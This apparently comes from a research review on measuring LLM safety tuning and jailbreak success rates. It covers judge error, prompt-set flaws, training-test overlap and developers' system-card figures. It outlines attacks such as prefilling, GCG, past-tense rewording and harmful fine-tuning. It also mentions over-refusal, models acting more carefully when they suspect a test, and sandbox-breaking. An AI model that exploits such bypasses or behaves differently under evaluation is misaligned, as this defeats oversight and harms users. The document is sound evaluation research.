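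The evidence for the clusters is stronger than the evidence about jailbreaks. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 harmful and harmless instructions in ordinary English, but their main jailbreak results come from the artificial language. They also analysed only successful attacks, so some resemblance to harmless inputs is unsurprising. However, the resemblance increased with the strength of the attack, as their explanation predicts.

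### The first few words of an answer

Safety tuning can also be shallow on the output side. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest once that token is there:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can bring the chance of a complete harmful answer close to zero just by teaching the model almost never to start one. The model would still finish a harmful answer if it started one. Ordinary safety data doesn't discourage this shortcut, because people don't write answers that begin by helping and then refuse.

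Qi and colleagues found signs of the shortcut in released models. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers also compared the safety-tuned and base models' next-token probabilities at each position in harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, an attack known as prefilling, the chat model's ASR was 42.1%.

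To address this, they made 256 synthetic "recovery examples" and mixed them with harmless instructions to train Llama 2 7B Chat further. Half the time the example response was an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal.

| Attack | Original ASR | ASR after recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
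| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The improvement on the last two attacks is more informative than the improvement on prefilling, because the training data closely resembled prefilling. However, the model remained vulnerable to training on harmful examples.

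In another experiment, Qi and colleagues tested whether the first few tokens also explain how later training undoes safety. They repeated the training on 100 harmful examples with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values. The ASR reached only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This is strong evidence that the early tokens matter. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose the penalty as a defence, but nobody can impose it on someone who has downloaded the weights.

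### Later tests of both claims

More recent studies suggest that shallowness depends on how a model is trained. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100 of an answer and resisted prefilling better. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to write a short assessment of the conversation before deciding whether to help. The trained model differs from an untuned one throughout the assessment, and the difference is largest near the decision and then fades. The effect therefore still comes early but no longer depends on a stock apology.

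Other work also suggests that safety tuning changes little inside a model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* cites studies that traced refusals in Llama models to 50 attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) or attributed over 90% of the safety effect to 5% of neurons. In another study it cites, changing a single neuron bypassed a model's safeguards.

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of how much a plain test can miss. It compares three models with 1.7 billion parameters. The first had ordinary safety tuning, the second was also pretrained on filtered and rewritten text, and the third, the paper's own, was pretrained on text with a short safety judgment after every 100 words or so. All three had ASRs near zero on direct requests. After training on harmful examples, the ASRs of the first two rose above 75%, while that of the third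 rose to 7%.

That comparison favours the third model somewhat, because the researchers prompted it to begin each answer with a safety judgment. They also mixed about 30 of each model's original tuning examples into the harmful data. When they removed both safeguards, as anyone with the weights could, the third model's ASR rose to 79.5%. Training on harmless data without the safeguards raised its ASR from zero to 20.75%.

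## Checks of the judges and the prompt sets

The 20.75% ASR in the last experiment, like all the earlier ones, depends on a judge's verdicts. Judges make mistakes, and some prompt sets have faults that no judge can correct, so researchers have begun to check both.

### How a judge's mistakes change the ASR

A judge can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags. If a share *a* of a model's answers is really harmful, the judge correctly flags TPR × *a* of all the answers and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − *a*). The ASR that researchers should expect to measure is the sum, as Chouldechova and colleagues show:

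$$E[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\times a+\text{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and safety tuning lowers the true ASR from 40% to 20%. Before tuning, the judge flags 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 42% of the answers. After tuning, it flags 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. The measured absolute reduction is 16 points instead of the true 20, and the measured relative reduction is 38% instead of 50%.

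The absolute reduction always shrinks by the same factor, TPR − FPR, which is 0.8 here. The relative reduction shrinks much more when the true ASR is low, because most of the flagged answers are then false alarms:

| True ASR | Measured ASR | True relative reduction | Measured relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | 42% to 26% | 50% | 38% |
| 10% to 5% | 18% to 14% | 50% | 22% |
| 2% to 1% | 11.6% to 10.8% | 50% | 7% |
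| 20% to 0% | 26% to 10% | 100% | 62% |

With this judge, even a perfectly safe model would have a measured ASR of 10%. Missed harmful answers distort the relative reduction less. If a judge caught only half of the harmful answers but never flagged a harmless one, the fall from 40% to 20% would appear as a fall from 20% to 10%, and the relative reduction would still be 50%.

The formula also means that when the ASR is very low, the judge can have raised only a few false alarms. Llama Guard measured an ASR of 0.9% for the large Llama model trained on Egida, so it can't have flagged more than about 1% of that model's harmless answers. If the 0.9% is far off, it must be because Llama Guard missed harmful answers.

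### Tuning can change the error rates

The table assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes before and after tuning, but tuning changes how a model writes. Suppose that the untuned model often gave rambling refusals, which the judge sometimes wrongly counted as help, and that the tuned model uses a stock refusal. This might cut the FPR from 0.1 to 0.02. If the true ASR stays at 40%, the measured ASR still drops from 42% to 37.2%, and the team would report a relative reduction of 11%.

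A tuned model may also apologise and then help anyway. If the apologies lower the judge's TPR from 0.9 to 0.7 and nothing else changes, the measured ASR falls from 42% to 34%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judge models and found that apologetic wording can distort the verdict on which of two sources is safer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) summarises their work and reports that an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. The effect may be smaller when a judge gives a yes-or-no verdict instead of choosing between sources.

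The bias can also make a safe model look dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1 gave safe answers in a distinctive way that two judges often misclassified as harmful, but rarely did so for other models. In another of their examples, a rule-based judge put one attack's ASR at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%, reversing which model appeared safer.

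A judge with good overall accuracy can still measure a difference between models that doesn't exist. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two models both have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. The judge measures an ASR of 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because it misses more of the first model's harmful answers and raises more false alarms on the second's. If these were the same model before and after tuning, the 14-point difference would look like an effect of the training.

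### How often judges agree with people

To check Llama Guard 3 8B, the judge in the Egida experiments, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues took 1,000 answers from ten models to random Egida requests. Five of the researchers labelled the answers as safe, unsafe or uncertain, with three people rating each answer. With uncertain labels excluded, the judge agreed with the raters 77.67% of the time on average, ranging from 74.22% for the oldest rater to 81.00% for one of the youngest. The three raters of each answer agreed with one another 75.48% of the time, and the team takes this as a sign that the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

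That comparison may understate how often the human raters agreed with each other. The 75.48% could be the share of answers on which all three raters chose the same label, a stricter test than agreement between two. If so, and if they used only "safe" and "unsafe", two raters agreed about 84% of the time on average, more often than they agreed with Llama Guard.

An agreement rate also combines the TPR and FPR, so a judge can have a respectable agreement rate while detecting no harmful answers. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, combined 100 harmful requests with nine kinds of jailbreak and collected 900 answers from each of two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Eight judges then followed the same written instructions to sort the same answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish.

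| Judge | Compliant answers from Qwen | Answers from Qwen that aren't refusals | Compliant answers from Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 38.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 52.4% | 0.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.1% | 61.4% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 54.8% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 16.9% | 52.0% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 58.7% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
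| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 61.2% | 18.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B classified none of Gemma's 900 answers as compliant, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of them. This was possible because the reference judge counted 71.6% of the answers as refusals, which are easy to recognise. Llama Guard is a dedicated safety classifier and may not share this weakness, but its agreement rate of 77.67% can't show whether it does.

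The small judges mostly classified compliant answers as "evasive". Bin Safi suggests that they judged answers by their form, since the instructions described evasion as a retreat into fiction, role play or educational overviews, and several of the jailbreaks ask for those forms. The reference judge classified 63 of Gemma's answers to past-tense requests as compliant, but Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B classified none of them that way. A team using such a judge would measure an ASR near zero for the past-tense attack both before and after tuning, and would conclude that the model had never been vulnerable to it.

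The better judges, which exclude the three small ones, gave compliance rates from 12.2% to 24.8% on Qwen's answers. Four people also labelled about 100 answers from each model. After weighting to represent all 900, their labels gave compliance rates of 27.1% for Qwen and 28.2% for Gemma, while the reference judge's labels on the same answers gave 16.5% and 14.9%. The reference judge therefore seems to miss quite a lot of harm. But the weighting reduces the Gemma sample's precision to that of 33 independent answers, so its 28.2% is uncertain by about 15 points either way. The people also used slightly different classes.

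Given these results, publishing how many answers the judge put in each class is an easy precaution. Readers can then spot a judge that needs checking, such as one that classed 180 answers as evasion and none as compliance.

### StrongREJECT's judge and its rivals

Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings when they developed StrongREJECT. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) later compared six judges on 730 answers that people had already labelled. Mu used the same Qwen model for every judge that needs a general-purpose model, so the StrongREJECT results apply to its instructions, not to the classifier its developers released.

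StrongREJECT's verdicts matched the human labels on 89.5% of the 400 answers in one collection and 93.0% of the 330 in the other. The second figure is more informative, because that collection contains no outright refusals. Mu's published scores imply that StrongREJECT flagged 65 of the 73 harmful answers in the second collection (a TPR of 89%) and 15 of the 257 others (an FPR of 6%), so the 0.9 and 0.1 in the example above are realistic for a fairly good judge. HarmBench's classifier matched the human labels almost as often as StrongREJECT on both collections.

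JADES, which breaks the request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each, was the best judge on both collections. It was right 92.3% of the time on the first and 95.2% on the second. The JADES team also built the first collection, which could have favoured their judge, but a rival team built the second.

JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, classified 85.5% of the second collection correctly, compared with about 78% for a judge that never flagged anything. The published scores imply that it flagged 85 answers, 55 of them correctly, and missed 18 harmful ones. These mistakes partly cancelled out, so it would have measured an ASR of 26% when the true figure was 22%. They wouldn't cancel in a before-and-after comparison, because if tuning halved the true ASR, a judge with the same error rates would measure a reduction of 27% instead of 50%.

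### Answers that had already fooled one judge

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, the largest of these audits, reports much worse results. Its researchers attacked four open models with 100 HarmBench requests and collected 6,642 human labels for the answers. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier, did only slightly better than guessing. For one judge, the researchers tried every possible threshold on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and none helped much.

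The contrast with Mu's results comes largely from how the researchers chose the answers. People labelled only those that StrongREJECT's released classifier had flagged. This removed the easy refusals, and the only harmless answers left were ones the classifier had wrongly flagged, which other judges with similar weaknesses were likely to misjudge too. A judge with accuracy near 50% on these answers may still do better than chance on a whole prompt set. The audit also can't show how often the judges miss harmful answers, since nobody labelled the answers that the classifier had passed.

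The human ratings are good evidence about false alarms. People rated 1,437 of the flagged answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so about 78% of the flags were wrong. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also notes that the lowest harm ratings were the most common, which fits the counts.) Many of these answers came from attacks that used many tries, up to 10,000 per request. False alarms build up over repeated tries just as harmful answers do. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, the chance of at least one flag in 100 tries is 63%. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest measured ASR relied on repeated tries, and it had the lowest ASR once the researchers allowed for false alarms.

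Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On some requests the four judges agreed almost completely and were still mostly wrong.

Human labels have limits too. The audit's labellers were told to mark an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the steps it gave wouldn't work. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Confusion is the Final Barrier* that successful jailbreaks don't correspond well to dangerous knowledge, and that judges tend to rely on toxic language. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers labelled 240 answers and, after discussing their differences, still classed 108 as ambiguous or partly compliant. On the 132 clear cases, GPT-4o agreed with them 78% of the time and Llama Guard 77%. The researchers had deliberately included many answers on which judges disagreed, so both judges would probably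 do better on an ordinary sample.

Few of these checks use answers from newly fine-tuned models. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) includes one that does, comparing human labels with GPT-4o's on 300 answers in ten languages from three fine-tuned models. People labeled 136 answers unsafe, and GPT-4o labeled 150. The totals are close, but GPT-4o could still have made many mistakes, because safe answers labeled unsafe and unsafe answers labeled safe offset each other in the totals.

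The difference between two judges can exceed the effect of tuning. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) used two judges to score the same 12 million answers from Qwen 2.5 3B. IBM's Granite model flagged 4.4% of them, and HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3%. A team that switched from Granite to HarmBench's classifier between two tests would report a 93% relative reduction in flagged answers, even though the model hadn't changed.

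### Correcting an ASR with a labelled sample

If a team knows its judge's error rates, it can work backwards from the measured ASR to the true one. Solving the earlier formula for *a* gives

$$a=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

In the first example, (42% − 10%)/0.8 = 40% and (26% − 10%)/0.8 = 20%, which are the true rates. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for model judges. To estimate the error rates, people label a random sample of the answers. The TPR is the share of the answers they labeled harmful that the judge flagged, and the FPR is the share of the answers they labeled harmless that it flagged.

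The labelled sample adds uncertainty. An FPR of 10% estimated from 100 harmless answers has a standard error of 3 points, which alone makes the corrected 20% uncertain by about 3 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to choose which answers to label so that the interval is as short as possible. With a poor judge, no reasonable sample is large enough. If the TPR is 0.55 and the FPR is 0.45, the formula divides by 0.1, so a 1-point error in the measured ASR becomes a 10-point error in the corrected ASR.

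People need to label answers from both the untuned and the tuned model, preferably without knowing which model wrote them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing the judge's error rates from the untuned model assumes that the judge treats both models alike. In the example with stock refusals, where the true ASR stayed at 40%, the old error rates would give a corrected ASR of (37.2% − 10%)/0.8 = 34% after tuning. The correction would enlarge the false reduction from 4.8 points to 6.

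An alternative called PPI++ always uses human labels for the model being evaluated. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's rate on all the answers and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels in the sample. For example, if the judge flags 26% of all the tuned model's answers, but flags 25% of the sample where people flag 20%, the corrected ASR is 21%.

Successful tuning makes the judge's TPR harder to estimate. If only 1% of the tuned model's answers are harmful, a random sample of 200 will contain only about two harmful answers. The team can instead label flagged and unflagged answers separately and add up the harm found in each group. In the first example after tuning, the judge flags 26% of the answers and is right about 69% of these, so 18% of all answers are both flagged and harmful. It also misses harm in 2.7% of the other answers, which adds 2% and brings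 the total to 20%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses only the first part, multiplying the measured ASR by the share of flags that are correct. This removes the false alarms but leaves out the missed harm. The relative reduction is still correct if the TPR is the same for both models.

### Requests that break no rule

If a test's requests are harmless, it can't measure harmful answers, even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues wrote to compare 17 jailbreaks, with ten prompts for each of 16 things that companies' usage policies forbid. Even without a jailbreak, the ASR on these prompts ranged from 31% to 52% depending on the model, and it reached 80% to 94% in categories such as adult content. One adult-content prompt is a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading.

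They then checked the ten prompts about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts that clearly broke no rule. Many of the ten are questions about whether the model *can* do something forbidden, and don't include the details it would need to do it. When asked in one prompt whether it could write campaign materials for various demographic groups, Llama 3 took this to mean a marketing campaign and asked for more information. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks succeeded over 80% of the time in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban. That figure is weak evidence about safety if most of the requests were acceptable or nearly so. The check covered only ten prompts from one set, so it doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

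In similar cases, Egida's raters used the "uncertain" label for answers to questions they doubted were harmful, such as why vegetarianism is the only ethical diet.

Harmless requests in a harmful prompt set can make over-refusal look like safety. Suppose that 20 of 100 prompts are harmless and the judge counts every direct answer as a successful attack. A model that correctly answers the harmless prompts and refuses the rest will have an ASR of 20%. If training makes it refuse those 20 as well, its ASR will fall to zero, and the team will report a loss of usefulness as a complete success. The only sure way to prevent this is to read the prompts before the test, which takes one person about a day for a few hundred prompts.

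Sets can also differ in difficulty even when all their requests are harmful. In Bin Safi's experiment, Qwen did not refuse 58.1% of the disguised requests from MaliciousInstruct and 42.8% of those from AdvBench, with the same jailbreaks and judge. Adjusting for topic removed about a quarter of this difference, and the rest could be due to chance.

### Test requests in the training data

Synthetic safety data often starts from public prompt sets, and researchers often test on the same sets. For example, AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT together supply 36% of the seeds in Egida. The seeds include every AdvBench request and 97 of the 100 malicious instructions that Bianchi and colleagues used as a test. Some of the StrongREJECT requests in Egida originally came from AdvBench.

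Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues kept such overlap out of their main test, but anyone who trains a model on Egida and then measures its ASR on AdvBench will be testing it partly on requests it was trained on. The prompt generators that Lee and colleagues compared raise the same concern because they also started partly from AdvBench.

Chouldechova and colleagues use this kind of overlap to show that an identical procedure doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer adds a benchmark to the training data between two versions of a model, the benchmark can no longer be used to compare them. In a test of safety data, the error nearly always makes the training look more effective, because only the tuned model was trained on the requests. Suppose that tuning lowers the ASR from 40% to 20% on new requests and to zero on those in the training data. If a quarter of the test requests were in the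 training data, the measured ASR after tuning is 15%, a relative reduction of 63% instead of the 50% found on new requests. Reporting the ASR separately for overlapping and new requests would reveal the difference.

Egida's developers removed near-duplicates with MinHash, a method that estimates how much text two items share. It catches copies with small edits but can miss reworded requests, which are common in synthetic data. HarmBench prohibits training on anything that means the same as a test request, so checking for violations requires comparing meanings or having a person read the closest matches.

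### How far benchmark prompts are from real ones

Prompts can also be recognizable as benchmark prompts by their wording. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The comparison measured similarity in two ways, using the words in each prompt and using a language model's numerical representation of its meaning. The average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning, while the average between benchmark prompts and real queries was about 0.06 by either measure.

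When prompts resemble each other this much, a model can learn to respond to their wording and not only to their harmfulness. Kim and Kim's experiments showed that a model can come to associate refusal with a single word, such as "steal". A model that has learned a benchmark's typical phrasing could do very well on it and still answer the same requests when they are worded differently. Kaur therefore recommends reporting how consistently a model behaves when testers reword the requests, and how much higher the ASR is on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

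Kaur also concludes that AdvBench and HarmBench cover a narrow range of possible attacks and are partly redundant. The evidence is mixed. On measures that compare whole collections, the two sets were about as far from each other as from the real queries, which is hard to reconcile with redundancy.

The distance from real queries is not surprising, because most people who use a chatbot aren't asking for anything harmful. Kaur notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M is a sample of ordinary use, so the comparison shows only that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They could still be close to what real attackers send, as their designers intended. Measuring that would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

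## What developers report about released models

Some companies that run chatbots build safety tests from real conversations and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. A system card usually compares a finished model with the company's earlier ones, whereas the experiments described so far compare a model before and after training on known data.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

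OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Production Benchmarks, a set of test conversations that resemble difficult examples from real use. The score is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's answers and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives something close to an ASR. OpenAI tests the model without the classifiers and other safeguards used in the product, so the score reflects the model's own behaviour.

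OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all its safety evaluations. Part of any gain over older models may come from how the test cases were selected, since newer models may have different weaknesses.

OpenAI acknowledges that the jailbreak test has the same bias. It uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, which attacker models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. Half the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. It evidently did use others for this, so at least some of Astra's safety data was synthetic.

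Including a held-out attacker is an improvement on testing with the training generator alone, but a combined score for both halves can hide a weakness against the held-out attacker. If a model refused every prompt from the training generator and 90% of those from the held-out attacker, its combined attack success rate would be 5%, but its rate against the held-out attacker would be 10%.

In another test, attackers read Astra's answers and adapt over several turns. The model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attempts, so the pass rate is 100% minus the K-try ASR with K = *n*. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models, although these attackers were also held out and quite different from those used in training. This result agrees with the experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which training on varied and successful synthetic prompts also protected a model against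 prompts from other generators.

The card reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injection attacks, up from 96.23%. These attacks hide instructions in material, such as a web page, that the model reads while doing something else. ASR fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a relative drop of 94%. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, compared with 18 before.

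### Anthropic's harmless response rates

Anthropic reports the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmlessly. It found rates of 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 and 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025. *Section 8*, which summarizes the appendix to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, compares that model with Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026. The last column of the table subtracts each rate from 100%.

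| Comparison | Model | Harmless responses | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 97.27% | 2.73% |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 1.24% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 99.2% | About 0.8% |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 2.16% |

Anthropic calls the 2025 change a slight improvement, which is fair for a 1.5-point rise in harmless responses, but it is also a 55% fall in the rate of harmful responses. In the 2026 change, harmless responses dropped by 1.4 points, which made harmful responses nearly three times as common. Detecting the 2025 fall in harmful responses with 80% power takes about 1,080 prompts for each model, by the formula for separate prompts.

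The tests also changed between system cards. According to *Section 8*, the Mythos Preview evaluation added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split one existing category and merged two others. A new category can change the overall rate considerably. If a model gives harmful answers to 0.5% of requests in each of ten equally large categories, adding an eleventh of the same size with a rate of 20% raises the overall rate to 2.3%, although the model hasn't changed. Illegal substances do seem to be a weak point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower harmless response rate than for Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests on that topic.

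### Scores near the ceiling

When a model's measured rate of harmful responses is below 1%, the judge's false alarms may account for much of that rate. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the newsletter writer thezvi worries that Claude models now do most of the evaluation reported in the system card. A judge that shares the tested model's blind spots could miss harmful responses, which would make the safety score too high.

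OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by writing harder tests. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said that its recent models performed almost perfectly on the standard set of forbidden requests, so the set was no longer useful for measuring progress. It created a harder set and planned to stop publishing results on the old one. Anthropic added experimental, harder sets of both harmful and harmless requests to its tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

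Ordinary tests for over-refusal have also become too easy. thezvi reports that Claude Opus 4.6 refuses 0.04% of harmless requests. This figure isn't comparable with the much higher refusal rates on XSTest, whose harmless questions are easier to mistake for harmful ones.

### Over-refusal in newer models

Anthropic's results for coding agents show a clearer tradeoff. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Claude Opus 5.5 had the opposite result in September. Of the models tested, it helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. This is the pattern to expect from the experiments when a developer mainly moves the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse.

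OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add excessive warnings. The experiments with harmless look-alikes and reasons showed that training can produce both improvements, but the system card doesn't establish that the same kind of training explains Astra's results.

Some published figures describe safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products released in November use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology, which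 implies that cybersecurity accounted for roughly three quarters of the earlier blocks.

The 55% reduction in blocks is relative and is given without a starting rate, so readers can't tell how many users would notice the change. Fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more harmful requests getting through, though Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. Because classifiers do the blocking, the figure is weak evidence of how the underlying model's own refusals have changed.

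### Why system cards don't isolate synthetic data

To measure the effect of synthetic safety data, a developer would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in that data. Comparing a model with its predecessor does not isolate this effect, because the predecessor had safety training too. Suppose that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 would both have had an ASR of 40% without safety training. The training would then have lowered the ASR by about 37 points in one and 39 in the other, but the published comparison would show only the 1.5-point difference. It would also not show how much of either reduction came from synthetic data.

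Two released models differ in many ways besides their safety data. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from what its pretraining data contained to how its answers were graded during reinforcement learning, and credits new training techniques for its resistance to jailbreaks. According to thezvi, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 on data from many sources, including some it generated internally. Such a list doesn't include how many examples concerned safety or what form their answers took. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (thezvi, 2026) found no meaningful difference between the training summary in the system card it discusses and those for earlier models, so readers can't tell from the summary whether the safety data changed.

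Test conditions also vary. In an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because these cover most use. Anthropic's 2025 comparison covers both the default mode and a mode with longer reasoning. Anthropic also found that a system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, an effect that doesn't come from training. Outsiders don't have the companies' test prompts, so they can't run one company's test on another's model. OpenAI advises against comparing even its own scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

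A model may also suspect that it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic therefore finds their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured ASR will be too low.

Open projects can avoid several of these problems. HPAI-BSC's model cards for the Egida models list the starting model and the synthetic dataset, and report both attack success rate and over-refusal before and after training. The large Llama model shows why readers need both measures. After training, it gave safe answers 99.1% of the time, similar to Claude Opus 4.6's rate on a different test, but it had also begun to refuse many harmless requests.

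### Nine disclosures and the Claude 2 example

Even a simple confidence interval requires the number of harmful answers and the total number of answers, or enough information to work them out. Kaur looked for these counts in nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one measured outcome came with exact figures for both counts. None of the documents reported how strongly results for related prompts or answers were correlated. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it predates the 2026 system cards.

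Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 gives exact counts. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts and compared its responses with a fixed refusal. Four responses were judged more harmful than the refusal, a rate of 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, so Claude 2 gave 1,640 answers in total. Kaur points out that the rate per answer, which is the rate that matters to users, can't be recovered. The 4 is a count of prompts, so dividing it by 1,640 answers, which gives 0.24%, doesn't produce that rate.

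The possible rate of harmful answers depends on how Anthropic combined the five answers to each prompt. If one harmful answer was enough for a prompt to count, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful answers, a rate of 0.24% to 1.22% in this sample. The 1.2% per prompt would then be a five-try ASR. If Anthropic instead averaged its judgments over the five answers, some of the other 324 prompts could also have produced harmful answers, and the rate could be higher. Kaur writes that, according to the model card, one of the four prompts caused problems in about half of its samples. Answers to the same prompt were therefore correlated, and the 1,640 answers can't be treated as independent.

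OpenAI's jailbreak results for Astra do include 95% confidence intervals, which is an improvement on most of the documents that Kaur reviewed. Readers can use an interval to estimate how many independent prompts a test contained. If the rate is *p* and the interval extends a distance *h* on each side, then

$$n\approx p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{h}\right)^2$$

A 95% refusal rate with an interval of ±2 points would correspond to about 456 prompts. This estimate is less reliable for rates near 100%, where intervals are lopsided, and it will be wrong if the developer treated related prompts as independent.

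### Grades from a shared benchmark

A shared benchmark makes developers' results easier to compare. AILuminate, from MLCommons, uses the same requests and grading rules for every system. Its official test draws on 12,000 secret prompts, which is enough to detect a fall in the rate of violating answers from 1% to 0.5%. It could still miss a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, which would take about 18,500 independent prompts per system to detect.

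Grading against a reference system helps readers interpret a percentage on this test. If the reference gives violating answers to 4% of the prompts, a system needs a rate of at most 2% to qualify for "Very Good". But safety training that reduced a system's rate from 2% to 0.2% would leave its grade unchanged, while a fall from 2.1% to 1.9% would raise it.

The limit for the top grade, "Excellent", is 0.1%, or 12 violating answers to 12,000 prompts. A system with exactly 12 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04% to 0.16%, so a system that just passes might well fail on another set of similar prompts.
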